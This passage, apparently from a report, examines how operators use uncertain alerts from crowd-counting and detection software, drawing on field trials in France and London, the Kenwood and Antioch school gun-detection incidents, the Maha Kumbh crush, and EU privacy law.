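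In experiments with numerical forecasts, people who see a single recommended number usually move their own forecast towards it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommended number and forecast again. On average, they gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65 if it came from a company's AI and 0.55 if it came from a personal AI or a human expert. At a weight of 0.6, an operator who would have guessed 520 people but sees an estimate of 460 would settle on 484. In *(De)Noise* (2024), people similarly moved most of their estimates towards an algorithm's prediction, left some unchanged and rarely moved away from it.

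In principle, a range tells the operator how far to move. If the operator's and the software's errors are independent and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight is

weight on the software = (operator's standard deviation)² / [(operator's standard deviation)² + (software's standard deviation)²]

If the operator's own guesses have a standard deviation of 60 people, the best weight to give the software's estimate is 0.69 when its standard deviation is 40, and 0.36 when it is 80. But an operator who always used a weight of 0.6 would be only slightly less accurate. The combined estimate would have a standard deviation of 34 instead of 33 in the first case, and 54 instead of 48 in the second. Showing a range therefore does not greatly improve the operator's best guess, though it matters more when a decision depends on a threshold, as in the gate example.

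A range can still be ambiguous when the limit falls inside it. Hullman and colleagues point out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, and intervals have the same problem. If an operator treats every number between 380 and 540 as equally likely, the chance of exceeding the limit of 500 appears to be about 25%, but with a bell curve it is 16%. Either figure justifies closing the gate if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless closure. If a miss is only four times as bad, closure is justified only when the chance is above 20%, so the operator would close the gate at 25% but leave it open at 16%. Displaying the probability of exceeding the limit next to the range would remove the ambiguity.

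Two experimental designs could help researchers test this with operators. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) assigned 445 people to work without AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. This separates the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of the prediction itself. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) used 16 images, 12 of which differed from the software's training data. A crowd-counting experiment could combine these designs by using both familiar and unfamiliar cameras and asking operators to decide whether to close a gate.

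### Words, numbers and pictures

Few experiments directly compare ways of displaying the same uncertainty. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people interpret percentages differently. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. Words are also ambiguous when nobody defines them, and "low confidence" might lead an operator to ignore an alert that the agreed rule requires them to act on.

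Jansen and colleagues review several experiments on uncertainty displays in automated vehicles. Bars and percentages reduced trust and made people slower to interact with the system than they were with no display. Symbols that signalled the system's limits increased trust and awareness of the situation. Lower trust is an improvement when people trust a system too much, so symbols are not better in general.

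Displays that change with each case seem preferable to a general warning. Rezaeian and colleagues cite research by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence information were less likely to follow an automated system blindly. But frequent changes can be distracting. In the automated-vehicle study, nine of the 25 people who commented complained about clutter, colours or flicker, and one reported headaches.

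Clinicians in the breast-cancer study reported more stress when the display added the suspected location of a tumour to the probabilities, but not when it also marked areas of high and low confidence. Because the stages came in a fixed order, this is only weak evidence about the effect of the format itself.

A people count changes from frame to frame, so a range recalculated for each frame would flicker too. The software could instead update a message such as "460, likely range 380 to 540, 16% chance of exceeding 500" every few seconds. The interval would have to be short enough to show a rapidly growing crowd in time.

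## Field trials and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided when the software would be wrong. In a working control room, errors come from rain, badly placed cameras and poorly chosen thresholds, and operators have other duties. The French trial of 2024 offers unusually detailed evidence about these conditions. The Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes used the software in about 70 places. The four organisations counted their own alerts, so the figures depend on the accuracy of their records.

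### Setting up each camera

Technicians had to draw the zones and enter the thresholds separately for each camera, which took days. SNCF began set-up nearly two weeks before its first events, RATP spent ten days on it before the Olympics, and Cannes had four days before its film festival.

Zones are hard to draw because a camera's picture is flat. A passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track, and the software then reports an intrusion. In SNCF stations, it also reported people getting on and off trains as intrusions. In dense groups, it missed people who were in the zone because others in front hid them.

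Conditions also changed after set-up. Technicians had adjusted the cameras in fine weather, but the Olympics began in heavy rain, and staff had to switch some cameras off for a while. The software was much less effective at night, and it worked better in station corridors than in open spaces. If someone knocked a camera, its zone no longer covered the right place, causing many false alerts and misses until technicians redrew it.

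Operators could not tell from the short alert message that the camera had shifted, because the message looked the same either way. A confidence score might not have revealed the problem either, since the software can correctly detect a person in a zone that is in the wrong place.

Staff found workable thresholds mainly by trial and error. At the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, a police operator needed several attempts to set them, and the police concluded that someone has to adjust them during the event. The organisations also set some thresholds high to avoid overloading their operators with alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movement so high that the software sent no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics.

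### How often the alerts were right

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusions, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. The software's results were uncertain for sudden crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. The table shows the main figures the organisations recorded.

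| Organisation and period | Type of alert | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
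| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |

SNCF also had five density alerts during the Olympics, all correct. It reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but this does not fit its other figures. The six events in the table presumably include the Olympics. If so, SNCF had at most 660 correct intrusion alerts during the Games. Adding 102 correct alerts for objects and five for density gives at most 767 correct alerts, or 78%.

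Density alerts were probably so accurate partly because the thresholds were high. A zone far above the limit is easy to classify, and most errors should occur near the limit. The software had trouble counting people when they were tightly packed and filmed from the high cameras that the police used, or when they were so close to a camera that their bodies were only partly visible.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. Of SNCF's 168 false object alerts during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles and lighting. The software sometimes flagged people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. Most of the correct alerts were of little use, because 81 of the 102 concerned cleaning equipment. Only 21 of the 270 object alerts, or 8%, were relevant to security.

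In Cannes, the only place to test firearm detection, an outstretched arm or a person scratching their nose could trigger an alert, and the software missed some guns that police officers were carrying. Firearm detection worked better at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and the set-up was more careful. Headlights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains set off fire alerts. During set-up, the police gave up on detecting fallen people because the software confused them with objects of a similar size.

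An alert can be correct without being useful. During the Olympics, RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts in 20 days, about 104 a day. They judged 1,569 of them correct and passed 14 to the security control post. Of the 346 density alerts, they judged 305 correct and passed on one.

A calibrated confidence score would have averaged about 88% on density alerts, but it would not have helped operators decide whether to send anyone. That decision depends on how dense the crowd is, whether people can still move and whether staff are already there. An estimate of the density, shown with its range, would at least have helped operators judge how dense the crowd was. For abandoned objects, a score that distinguished luggage from benches could have saved operators a lot of checking.

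### What the alerts led to

Few alerts led to action on the ground. The Comité d'évaluation credits the software with one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, six of them for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. In Cannes, municipal police went to check one suspected weapon, which was a blunt sword someone had won at the funfair.

Such totals depend heavily on definitions. RATP claims 62 "operational interventions" based on alerts, but the committee says operators referred 62 cases to the control post and only some led to an intervention. The Paris police recorded 55 useful alerts that allowed the command room to act during the Paralympics, but the committee counts only one police intervention in the whole trial.

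No density alert led operators to send a team. Crowds usually form at exits and ticket offices, where staff are already present, and the Olympics brought exceptional numbers of police. The trial therefore gives little idea of how density alerts would work at an understaffed station on an ordinary evening. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where patrols could not continuously cover the large, uninhabited area it monitored near the rowing events.

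Staff still liked the software. Five of six SNCF operators wanted the trials to continue, and one said that false alerts did not bother him because he always understood their cause. RATP's staff were similarly positive. Police opinions were more mixed, and one officer said the software was perhaps the future but not the present. SNCF's participants had all volunteered, so they may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues. Liking a system is also a poor guide to whether people rely on it appropriately, as the laboratory experiments on trust showed.

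Some of the operators' complaints concern screen design. Police operators wanted a sound with each alert so they would not have to keep watching a separate screen. SNCF's operators sometimes struggled to find what had triggered an alert. Adding an error range to the software would not solve these problems.

In *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) conclude that the results are too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. Apart from the Games, most events lasted no more than two or three days, and the four organisations tested only two products. All four wanted to continue, and the senators favoured a longer trial with some changes. They also argue that the number of interventions should not be the only measure of success, because an alert can help an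 operator to rule out a danger. That is fair, but a quick check that finds nothing helps only if the operator would otherwise have spent longer on it or worried about the wrong camera.

### Too many alerts

The French trial failed most clearly at the Cannes film festival. The software sent 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about two a minute, day and night, to a single officer on each shift. Officers handled 25,639 of them, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene. They did not handle the other 11,555.

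A probability on each alert might have helped, because the software could then have listed the most likely alerts first. For later events, Cannes raised the thresholds and chose better cameras, and officers who had found the first test discouraging became satisfied with the system. Nobody measured how many real incidents the higher thresholds excluded.

Transport for London (TfL) ran a longer trial at Willesden Green, a small Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the software analysed footage from existing cameras that were about 20 years old. It sent alerts about people near the platform edge, intruders, wheelchair users at a station without a lift, and many other things. Station supervisors, unlike the French operators, received one or more pictures with each alert. They could mark the alert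 as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid.

Supervisors received more than 19,000 alerts over the year, about 55 a day by TfL's count, and acknowledged just over 60% of them. Use of the system was voluntary, and responses declined in the later months. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL therefore set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which lowers the average without making anyone respond sooner.

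Staff response was weakest for the alerts that TfL had designed to help prevent suicides and accidents, where a delay could matter most. The system sent these alerts when, for example, someone stayed beyond the yellow line for more than 30 seconds or sat on a bench for more than ten minutes. Staff acknowledged only 36% of the 4,500 alerts. Most of them were probably triggered by harmless behaviour, since people often sit on benches for ten minutes, and supervisors may have learned to ignore them. Still, more than 300 alerts led a supervisor to announce that passengers should stand back.

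TfL reports that supervisors marked only 1% of alerts as invalid, or about 190 of 19,000, but this probably understates the errors. The detector for unfolded bicycles and e-scooters alone sent 644 alerts, and TfL switched it off because it could not distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters and produced many false alerts. Supervisors acknowledged 63% of alerts in that category, so they probably handled about 400 from this detector. Many supervisors may have cleared false alerts as "valid, no action" or without looking closely. If so, using their responses to calibrate a confidence score would make the software appear far more reliable than it was.

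The litter detector correctly found newspapers and paper cups, but it sent so many alerts that frustrated staff asked TfL to disable it.

### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watch list. When the software reports a match, officers decide whether to stop the person, so results from its use give some indication of how people treat doubtful alerts outside the laboratory.

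London's Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people after using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a false-alert rate of 0.0003% among more than three million faces, which amounts to ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, and none was arrested.

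Officers approached people after six of ten false alerts. Speaking to someone is also a way to check a match, so this is not necessarily over-trust. With so few cases, the long-run share of false alerts that lead to an approach could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The figures also leave out correct alerts that officers wrongly dismissed, which the police may never find out about.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The Metropolitan Police told the BBC that the imbalance was not statistically significant, given the small sample. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half of them were black, but only about 0.2% of the time if 30% were.

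The rate per face also doesn't show how often an alert is right. If every arrest followed a correct alert, the Metropolitan Police had at least 972 alerts, of which at most about 1% were false. By June 2026, British Transport Police cameras at London railway stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is the same false-alert rate per face as the Metropolitan Police's, 0.0003%, but the only alert up to then was false. Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026) reports that the trial ended with more than half a million faces scanned, one false alert and no arrests.

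The absence of correct alerts could mean that nobody on the watch list passed the cameras, or that the software missed those who did. The published totals don't show which. In Croydon, south London, police made 173 arrests in six months as more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At that rate, 330,000 faces would have led to about 120 arrests. Different watch lists and locations could explain the gap, but so could missed matches.

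Most people flagged by the Metropolitan Police's system were not wanted for arrest, according to a campaigner quoted in Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*. A correct match does not always justify an arrest, so the software's accuracy rate does not show how often an alert justifies action. The same is true of RATP's density alerts.

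In the Croydon pilot, staff monitored the cameras remotely and officers on the ground made the stops, so it resembles a control room more closely than the usual police van does. The Metropolitan Police plan to extend this arrangement to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Recording what the remote staff decided before the officers saw the person would usefully separate the effect of the software from that of meeting someone face to face.

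### Events that nobody recorded

Unlike false alerts, missed events usually leave no record. If the 359 correct density alerts recorded by the Paris police covered all the dangerous crowds, the software detected 100% of them. If it missed another 359, it detected only half. In both cases 90% of its alerts were right, so the figures in the French table cannot be used to distinguish a sensitive system from one that misses most crowds.

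To find incidents the software missed, people have to watch the same video independently of it. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked the organisations to do this for a sample, but only some did, and only occasionally. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols in a restricted area, and nobody had checked whether others had passed. When the committee asked, the police confirmed that there had been only two. The committee also wanted staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag or entering a closed zone, and see whether an alert followed.

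SNCF searched its incident records for events that the software should have reported but had not, and found none. The records contain only events that someone noticed, so the search could not rule out other missed events. After problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF examined its density cameras and found that none of them could have captured excessive crowding. The software had made no error on those pictures, but an operator who took the lack of an alert as reassurance about the whole station would have been wrong. An error range around each camera's count would not have helped, because it covers only the people in that camera's zone. Operators also need to know which areas have no camera.

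TfL did look for missed detections in one category, fare evasion. Its team watched hours of recordings, noted people who had evaded fares without triggering an alert, and used these examples to retrain the software. Alerts then rose sharply, to more than 26,000 by the end of the trial. The software had clearly been missing much of the fare evasion, although TfL did not publish the share it missed before or after retraining.

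When two observers work independently, the overlap between their detections can be used to estimate how many events each one missed. Suppose staff notice 20 dangerous crowds and the software sends alerts for 15 of them. If the software is equally likely to detect the crowds that staff missed, it detects about 75% of all dangerous crowds. This estimate is too high if staff and software tend to miss the same crowds, such as those behind a pillar or in the dark.

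### Software counts and human counts

The same difficulty affects tests of people-counting software. Ward, Antonucci and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Computer-Vision Based Crowd Monitoring System*, studied the problem for CrowdVision, whose software counts people mainly in airports. Many of its customers require proof of at least 95% accuracy, but two people counting the same video often differ by more than the error allowed for the software, even when they can pause and replay it.

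At nine airport locations, two people and the software each counted passengers crossing a line. The two people's counts had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, and the software's counts had an average correlation of 0.93 with theirs. The results varied widely between locations. At one, the two people's counts had a correlation of 0.99, but the software's correlation with them was only about 0.75. At three others, the software's counts correlated better with each person's than the two people's counts did with each other. An error range based on all nine locations would therefore be misleading at some of them.

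Correlation also doesn't reveal consistent errors. Software that always reported half the true number would correlate perfectly with an accurate human count, but an operator who relied on it would keep the gate open until the crowd was twice the permitted size.

Ward and colleagues used the overlap between two people to estimate the true total. They matched the times at which each person had recorded a passenger, and sorted the passengers into those recorded by both (A), only by the first person (B) and only by the second (C). The unknown number missed by both is D, and the true total n is A + B + C + D. If both people miss passengers at the same rate and never count anyone twice, that rate is

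error rate = 1 − (2A + B + C) / (2n)

The two people counted 1,100 and 1,101 passengers, and the most likely true total was 1,109. Ward and colleagues give the human error rate as 8%, but this appears to be a slip. The two counts add up to 2,201, and twice the estimated total is 2,218, so the formula gives 1 − 2,201/2,218, or about 0.8%. An error rate of 8% would imply a true total of about 1,196.

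Even 0.8% could be too low. The method assumes that the two people make independent errors, but they were watching the same pictures, so both would miss a passenger hidden from the camera. Such cases are rare in this test because the cameras hung from the ceiling. With a street camera pointed across a dense crowd, both people could miss the whole back row and still agree.

Counting in person is not a reliable alternative. Ward and colleagues cite one study in which observers with clickers or paper sheets counted 8% to 25% too few pedestrians, and another in which errors stayed within about 1.5%. They recommend shorter counting periods and comparing the paths of individual people, because overcounts and undercounts can cancel out in a total. They needed at least 20 paired counts for a stable estimate of how far the software and a person typically differed. Those counts would have to include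 busy periods, since the differences between people's counts seemed to grow once more than about 80 passengers crossed in five minutes.

The calibration methods described earlier treat hand counts as the truth, so errors in those counts affect the ranges. Random human errors make the ranges somewhat too wide. If the annotators and the software miss the same people, the ranges will be centred too low, and comparing them with the hand counts will not reveal the error.

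### Testing what operators see

None of these trials compared operators who saw an indication of uncertainty with operators who did not. The French trial could have made a similar comparison, because RATP wanted to show operators the software's markings and SNCF did not. Alternating shifts with and without the markings would have tested both companies' views. A venue could test showing error ranges in the same way.

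Real incidents are too rare to test whether operators catch more dangerous crowds when the software shows a range instead of a bare count. If operators catch 70% with a bare count and 85% with a range, researchers would need about 120 incidents with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SNCF had seven interventions in its whole trial, none of them for crowding. Researchers would therefore have to use recorded clips of crowds already counted by hand and mix them into the operators' normal work. Some clips should show crowds that the software undercounted, because those are the cases in which a range could prevent a mistake.

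## Incidents in which an alert or a count misled people

Trial statistics show how many alerts were correct, but rarely what happened after a particular false one. Investigations of single incidents can trace an alert from the camera to the people who acted on it, and sometimes show where someone's doubt about it was not passed on.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use software from the company Omnilert, which searches the video from existing cameras for objects that resemble guns. Omnilert's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before the school system receives them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

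The software flagged something in Allen's hand. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert's monitoring team thought it looked like a gun and within seconds forwarded the image, a short video and the camera's location. Five school employees and ten people in the police department received the notification. The table follows the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

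| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

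Police came with guns drawn, ordered several people to the ground, and handcuffed and searched Allen. They found no weapon.

The school system sent a cancellation message, but the principal overlooked it. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

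Under the school system's rules, only its central safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and principals receive them "for awareness purposes". Even the school system seems to have been unclear about the rules. Its spokesperson first told the Banner that the principal, who had reported the alert to a police officer, had followed protocol, but later said that principals should contact the central security staff. The inspector general could not confirm that principals had attended training on the software, because the school system supplied no attendance records.

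A police department representative had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but the officers at the school apparently didn't know this.

The officers looked at the picture only after searching Allen, and several thought the object in it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Allen agreed. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the object still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. All of these people already knew what the object was, so their opinions are weak evidence of how it would have looked to a reviewer at the time. The quick cancellation is better evidence, because the three reviewers did not know what the object was.

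The inspector general also found that the software had shown no bias, because it responds to objects and movement and does not use a person's race. Allen and the three friends who are now suing with him are black. Software that does not use race can still make more errors with some groups, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish against dark skin. To rule out bias, investigators would have to compare false-alert rates between groups. Allen's grandfather raised the separate question of whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

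### Would a confidence score have helped?

The alert may already have included a score, a 90% probability that a gun was present, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). The organisation represents the four students, and no court has yet tested the claim. In the Banner's report, the principal mentions the video and the enlarged picture but no score.

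If the principal saw the 90% score and believed it, that was a reason to call the police. By the rule used earlier for the gate, not calling would have made sense only if a needless armed response were more than nine times as bad as a missed gun. A lower score might not have changed the decision, because most people would be alarmed by even a 10% chance of a gun at a school.

The score was probably much too high for the conditions the software was working in. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in the county. Of the alerts they forwarded over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That is fewer than four calls for every 10,000 flagged objects. According to the lawsuit, this means that more than 99% of the alerts were false, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects worth inspecting. Even so, if the software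 is well calibrated, few of these alerts should have scores of 90%.

An inflated score can also make people doubt a correct cancellation. Suppose that reviewers cancel 95% of alerts about harmless objects and mistakenly cancel 5% of alerts about real guns. If an alert starts with a 90% chance of showing a gun, a cancellation reduces the chance to 32%, and a cautious principal might still call the police. If the chance was 1% to begin with, the cancellation reduces it to about 0.05%. (This treats the reviewers' judgement as independent of the software's, which is only partly true, since both used the same camera.)

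By 7:17 pm, the principal needed to know the alert's current status more than its original score. A score calculated at 7:04 describes the picture, so it stays at 90% even after three people have found the object harmless. Omnilert could have made the link open a prominent cancellation notice, with the picture behind it, so that anyone opening the alert late would see the decision first.

The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and training senior staff and police twice a year. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told the Banner that the district had had no false positives and that "principals are not security experts". The district is smaller,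 so its record is not directly comparable. A drawback of restricting alerts is that fewer people can object if the security team mistakenly cancels an alert about a real gun.

The county's school superintendent said that the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the students' lawsuit mainly concerns what happened next. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses school officials of using the technology without any protocols to protect students against false alerts. The cancellation shows that protocols did exist, but they did not stop a cancelled alert from reaching armed officers.

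### A gun that the software missed

In January 2025, a 17-year-old with a handgun killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras but sent no alert before the shooting began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. The company said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

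A confidence score could not have helped here, because there was no alert to attach it to. Staff would have needed to know where in the building, and at what distance, the cameras could detect a handgun. A supplier can test this before the system goes live by having someone carry a replica past each camera. The results would be more useful than an average detection rate, which is a poor guide to performance in a particular corridor.

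In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The student alleges that Omnilert advertised "unparalleled reliability" and did not adequately disclose that distance, lighting, camera placement and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. Omnilert's explanation of the miss supports the claim that distance matters. The dispute is partly about what Omnilert told its customer beforehand, which the court has yet to decide.

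According to NewsChannel 5, the complaint also says that after the shooting Omnilert added a warning that the system could produce "false alerts" and needed human verification to reduce them. Such a warning would be relevant to Kenwood, but it would not have prepared anyone for Antioch, because human verification can only remove alerts and cannot find a gun that the software has missed.

With a lower alert threshold, the system can detect some distant or partly hidden guns, but it may still miss one that covers only a few pixels. The school would then need a closer camera.

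### The crush at the Maha Kumbh

Before dawn on 29 January 2025, a crowd crush ahead of one of the main bathing rituals killed at least 30 people and injured more than 90 at the Maha Kumbh Mela in Prayagraj, northern India. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) puts the death toll at nearly 40. The festival takes place every 12 years, and hundreds of millions of Hindus come over six weeks to bathe where the Ganges and Yamuna rivers meet.

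The organisers had promoted their use of AI to manage the crowds. About 2,750 cameras covered the 4,000-acre site, and about 250 of them had AI software, according to The Tribune, though DW puts the number with AI at more than 300. Officials said the system measured crowd density at the bathing steps, the number of people entering the site each minute and crowd build-up at important junctions. They also used drones to see when the density reached set thresholds.

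Only 250 cameras, or one in eleven, had AI, an average of one for every 16 acres. The organisers presumably concentrated them at the steps and junctions, which was sensible but would have left larger gaps elsewhere.

Before the crush, an official said that the software tracked the flow and density of people at various entrances, and that staff added up the figures and interpolated from them, according to DTiNews' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at world's biggest gathering* (2025). Interpolation estimates an unmeasured value from measured ones nearby. If the density is two people per square metre at one junction and four at the next, simple interpolation gives three halfway between them, even if a barrier there has raised the actual density to eight. Interpolation works well when density changes gradually and is least reliable at a sudden bottleneck, where a crush is most likely.

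Small errors in counting people entering and leaving can also hide a growing crowd. Suppose 6,000 people are in an area of 2,000 square metres, a density of three per square metre. Every minute, 1,000 more enter and 900 leave. After 40 minutes, the area holds 10,000 people, or five per square metre. If the software counts 5% too few people entering and 5% too many leaving, it records 950 entries and 945 exits per minute. After 40 minutes, its estimate is 6,200 people, or 3.1 per square metre, which misses 3,800 of the 4,000 people added.

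An error range would be very useful to an operator here, because the bare figure of five people per minute looks reassuring. If each flow could be wrong by 5%, the crowd is growing by "5 people per minute, give or take 95", so the operator can't rule out that the area is filling quickly.

This example shows a weakness of the method but does not establish that the weakness helped cause the disaster. The site-wide figures do not give the density where people died or show whether the software raised an alarm there in time. Investigators would need the control room's logs and the camera positions to determine both, and it would be unfair to blame or clear the counting system without that evidence.

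Before the crush, the authorities had said their technology would help them gather accurate estimates of crowd sizes, Dawn reported. Calling an estimate accurate does not give its margin of error. A crowd's size also doesn't show how dense it is at one place, so an estimate of total attendance could be within 1% of the truth while crowding on a single path became deadly.

To be useful, a timely alarm would also have required a way to relieve the crowd. People at the back of a dense crowd cannot see the danger at the front, and more people may keep arriving. For the bathing day on 12 February, the authorities banned all but essential and emergency vehicles from the site starting the previous morning, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), an Indian government agency. They also temporarily closed Prayagraj Sangam station around the main bathing dates. Such measures take hours to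 have an effect, so operators need a crowd forecast with its likely error, as well as an alarm when a place is already full.

### Over-trust, ignored warnings and lost doubt

The main failure at Kenwood was in communication. Three people had correctly rejected the alert, but their decision did not reach the officers who acted. The Lawyers' Committee accuses those involved of "missing or ignoring clear evidence there was no gun". The two call for different remedies. If the principal had read the cancellation and called the police anyway, the school system would need to find out why its principals distrust its safety staff. The inspector general's findings suggest that the principal missed it, which is largely a problem of screen design and training.

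Over-trust may also have played a part earlier, when Omnilert's monitoring team confirmed the alert. The team knew the software had flagged the object, and in the face-matching experiments people often gave up a correct answer when software contradicted it. But the object may simply have looked like a gun. Showing the same clip, mixed in with ordinary clips, to reviewers who did not know about the alert would help distinguish these explanations.

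At Antioch, over-trust would mean that the school relied on the absence of alerts, for example by reducing other checks. The lawsuit's allegations about advertising concern trust in the system at the time of purchase, long before any operator used it.

None of the three cases clearly involves people ignoring a correct warning. The unanswered platform alerts at Willesden Green come closer, although TfL did not link any of them to an accident. The Maha Kumbh crush would be such a case if an alarm sounded and nobody acted on it. It would be a case of over-trust if the cameras covered the area and officials relied on a reading that was too low. If no camera measured the density there, the problem was a gap in coverage, which fits none of the three kinds.

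Cases like these cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs. Reporters and lawyers take up an incident because someone was hurt or frightened, and an alert rarely makes the news if everyone notices that it was cancelled. In November 2025, staff at Parkville High, another Baltimore County school, moved students after an AI alert, and police found no threat, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. A failure rate cannot be calculated from two such incidents among thousands of alerts, because other needless police responses may have gone unreported.

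After the Kenwood incident, a Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert's information helped prevent bad outcomes, but such success stories are selected too. The public could estimate how often a cancellation fails to reach people only if the county published how many alerts were cancelled and how many of those were still followed by a call to the police.

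## Laws and official guidance on counting people in public

Neither the EU AI Act nor French law requires counting software to show its operator an error range with each count. The AI Act requires suppliers to state how accurate their software is only for uses it classes as high-risk, which normally don't include counting people without identifying them. French law may even rule out a range, because it limits what the software can report. Most rules protect the privacy of the people filmed, and few deal with the accuracy of the count.

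### Privacy when images are deleted at once

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who is or could be identified. A video frame is therefore personal data if someone could recognise a passer-by in it. Many counting systems analyse such a frame for a fraction of a second and then delete it, but the GDPR still applies, because collecting and analysing a picture is already processing.

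A count of people usually isn't personal data, since "460 people" contains no information about any one of them. But a very small count can be, because "one person left at 3 am" is information about a particular person if only one person lives in the building.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, takes a similar approach in its Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices. A camera so high up that its footage can't be linked to a specific person falls outside the GDPR. A ceiling sensor that records only blurred shapes might too, but an ordinary street camera does not.

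An organisation that counts people with such a camera needs a legal basis. Consent is impractical, because nobody can ask everyone who crosses a square. A public authority would normally rely on a public task set out in law, and a private venue on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people filmed. (Police work against crime falls under a separate EU directive.) The cameras must also be necessary for the organisation's purpose, which is hard to show if a turnstile would count visitors just as well.

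The guidelines call for a sign that people can read before they enter the filmed area. It should give the purpose, the organisation responsible and people's rights, with fuller details available elsewhere. A sign that mentions only CCTV would leave people unaware that software is analysing the pictures.

The right to object is harder to respect. People can object to processing on either of these legal bases for reasons connected with their own situation, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But a camera above a square cannot leave out one person, because the software would have to recognise her in order to ignore her, and a counting system is supposed to avoid recognising people.

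The CNIL concluded in July 2022 that using AI video software to detect suspicious or criminal behaviour needed its own law. Dumont and de La Gontrie quote its view that this software changes both the degree and the nature of remote surveillance in the street. The CNIL made an exception for statistics that are anonymous totals with no immediate operational use. A city can rely on that exception if it counts pedestrians for a month to decide how wide a pavement should be, but an operator who uses a live count to close a gate probably cannot, even if the cameras and software are identical.

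Under the GDPR, a venue could reasonably argue that the count is still only a statistic, because closing a gate is not a decision about any particular person. The GDPR describes statistical purposes in roughly those terms, but the argument does not meet the CNIL's narrower condition.

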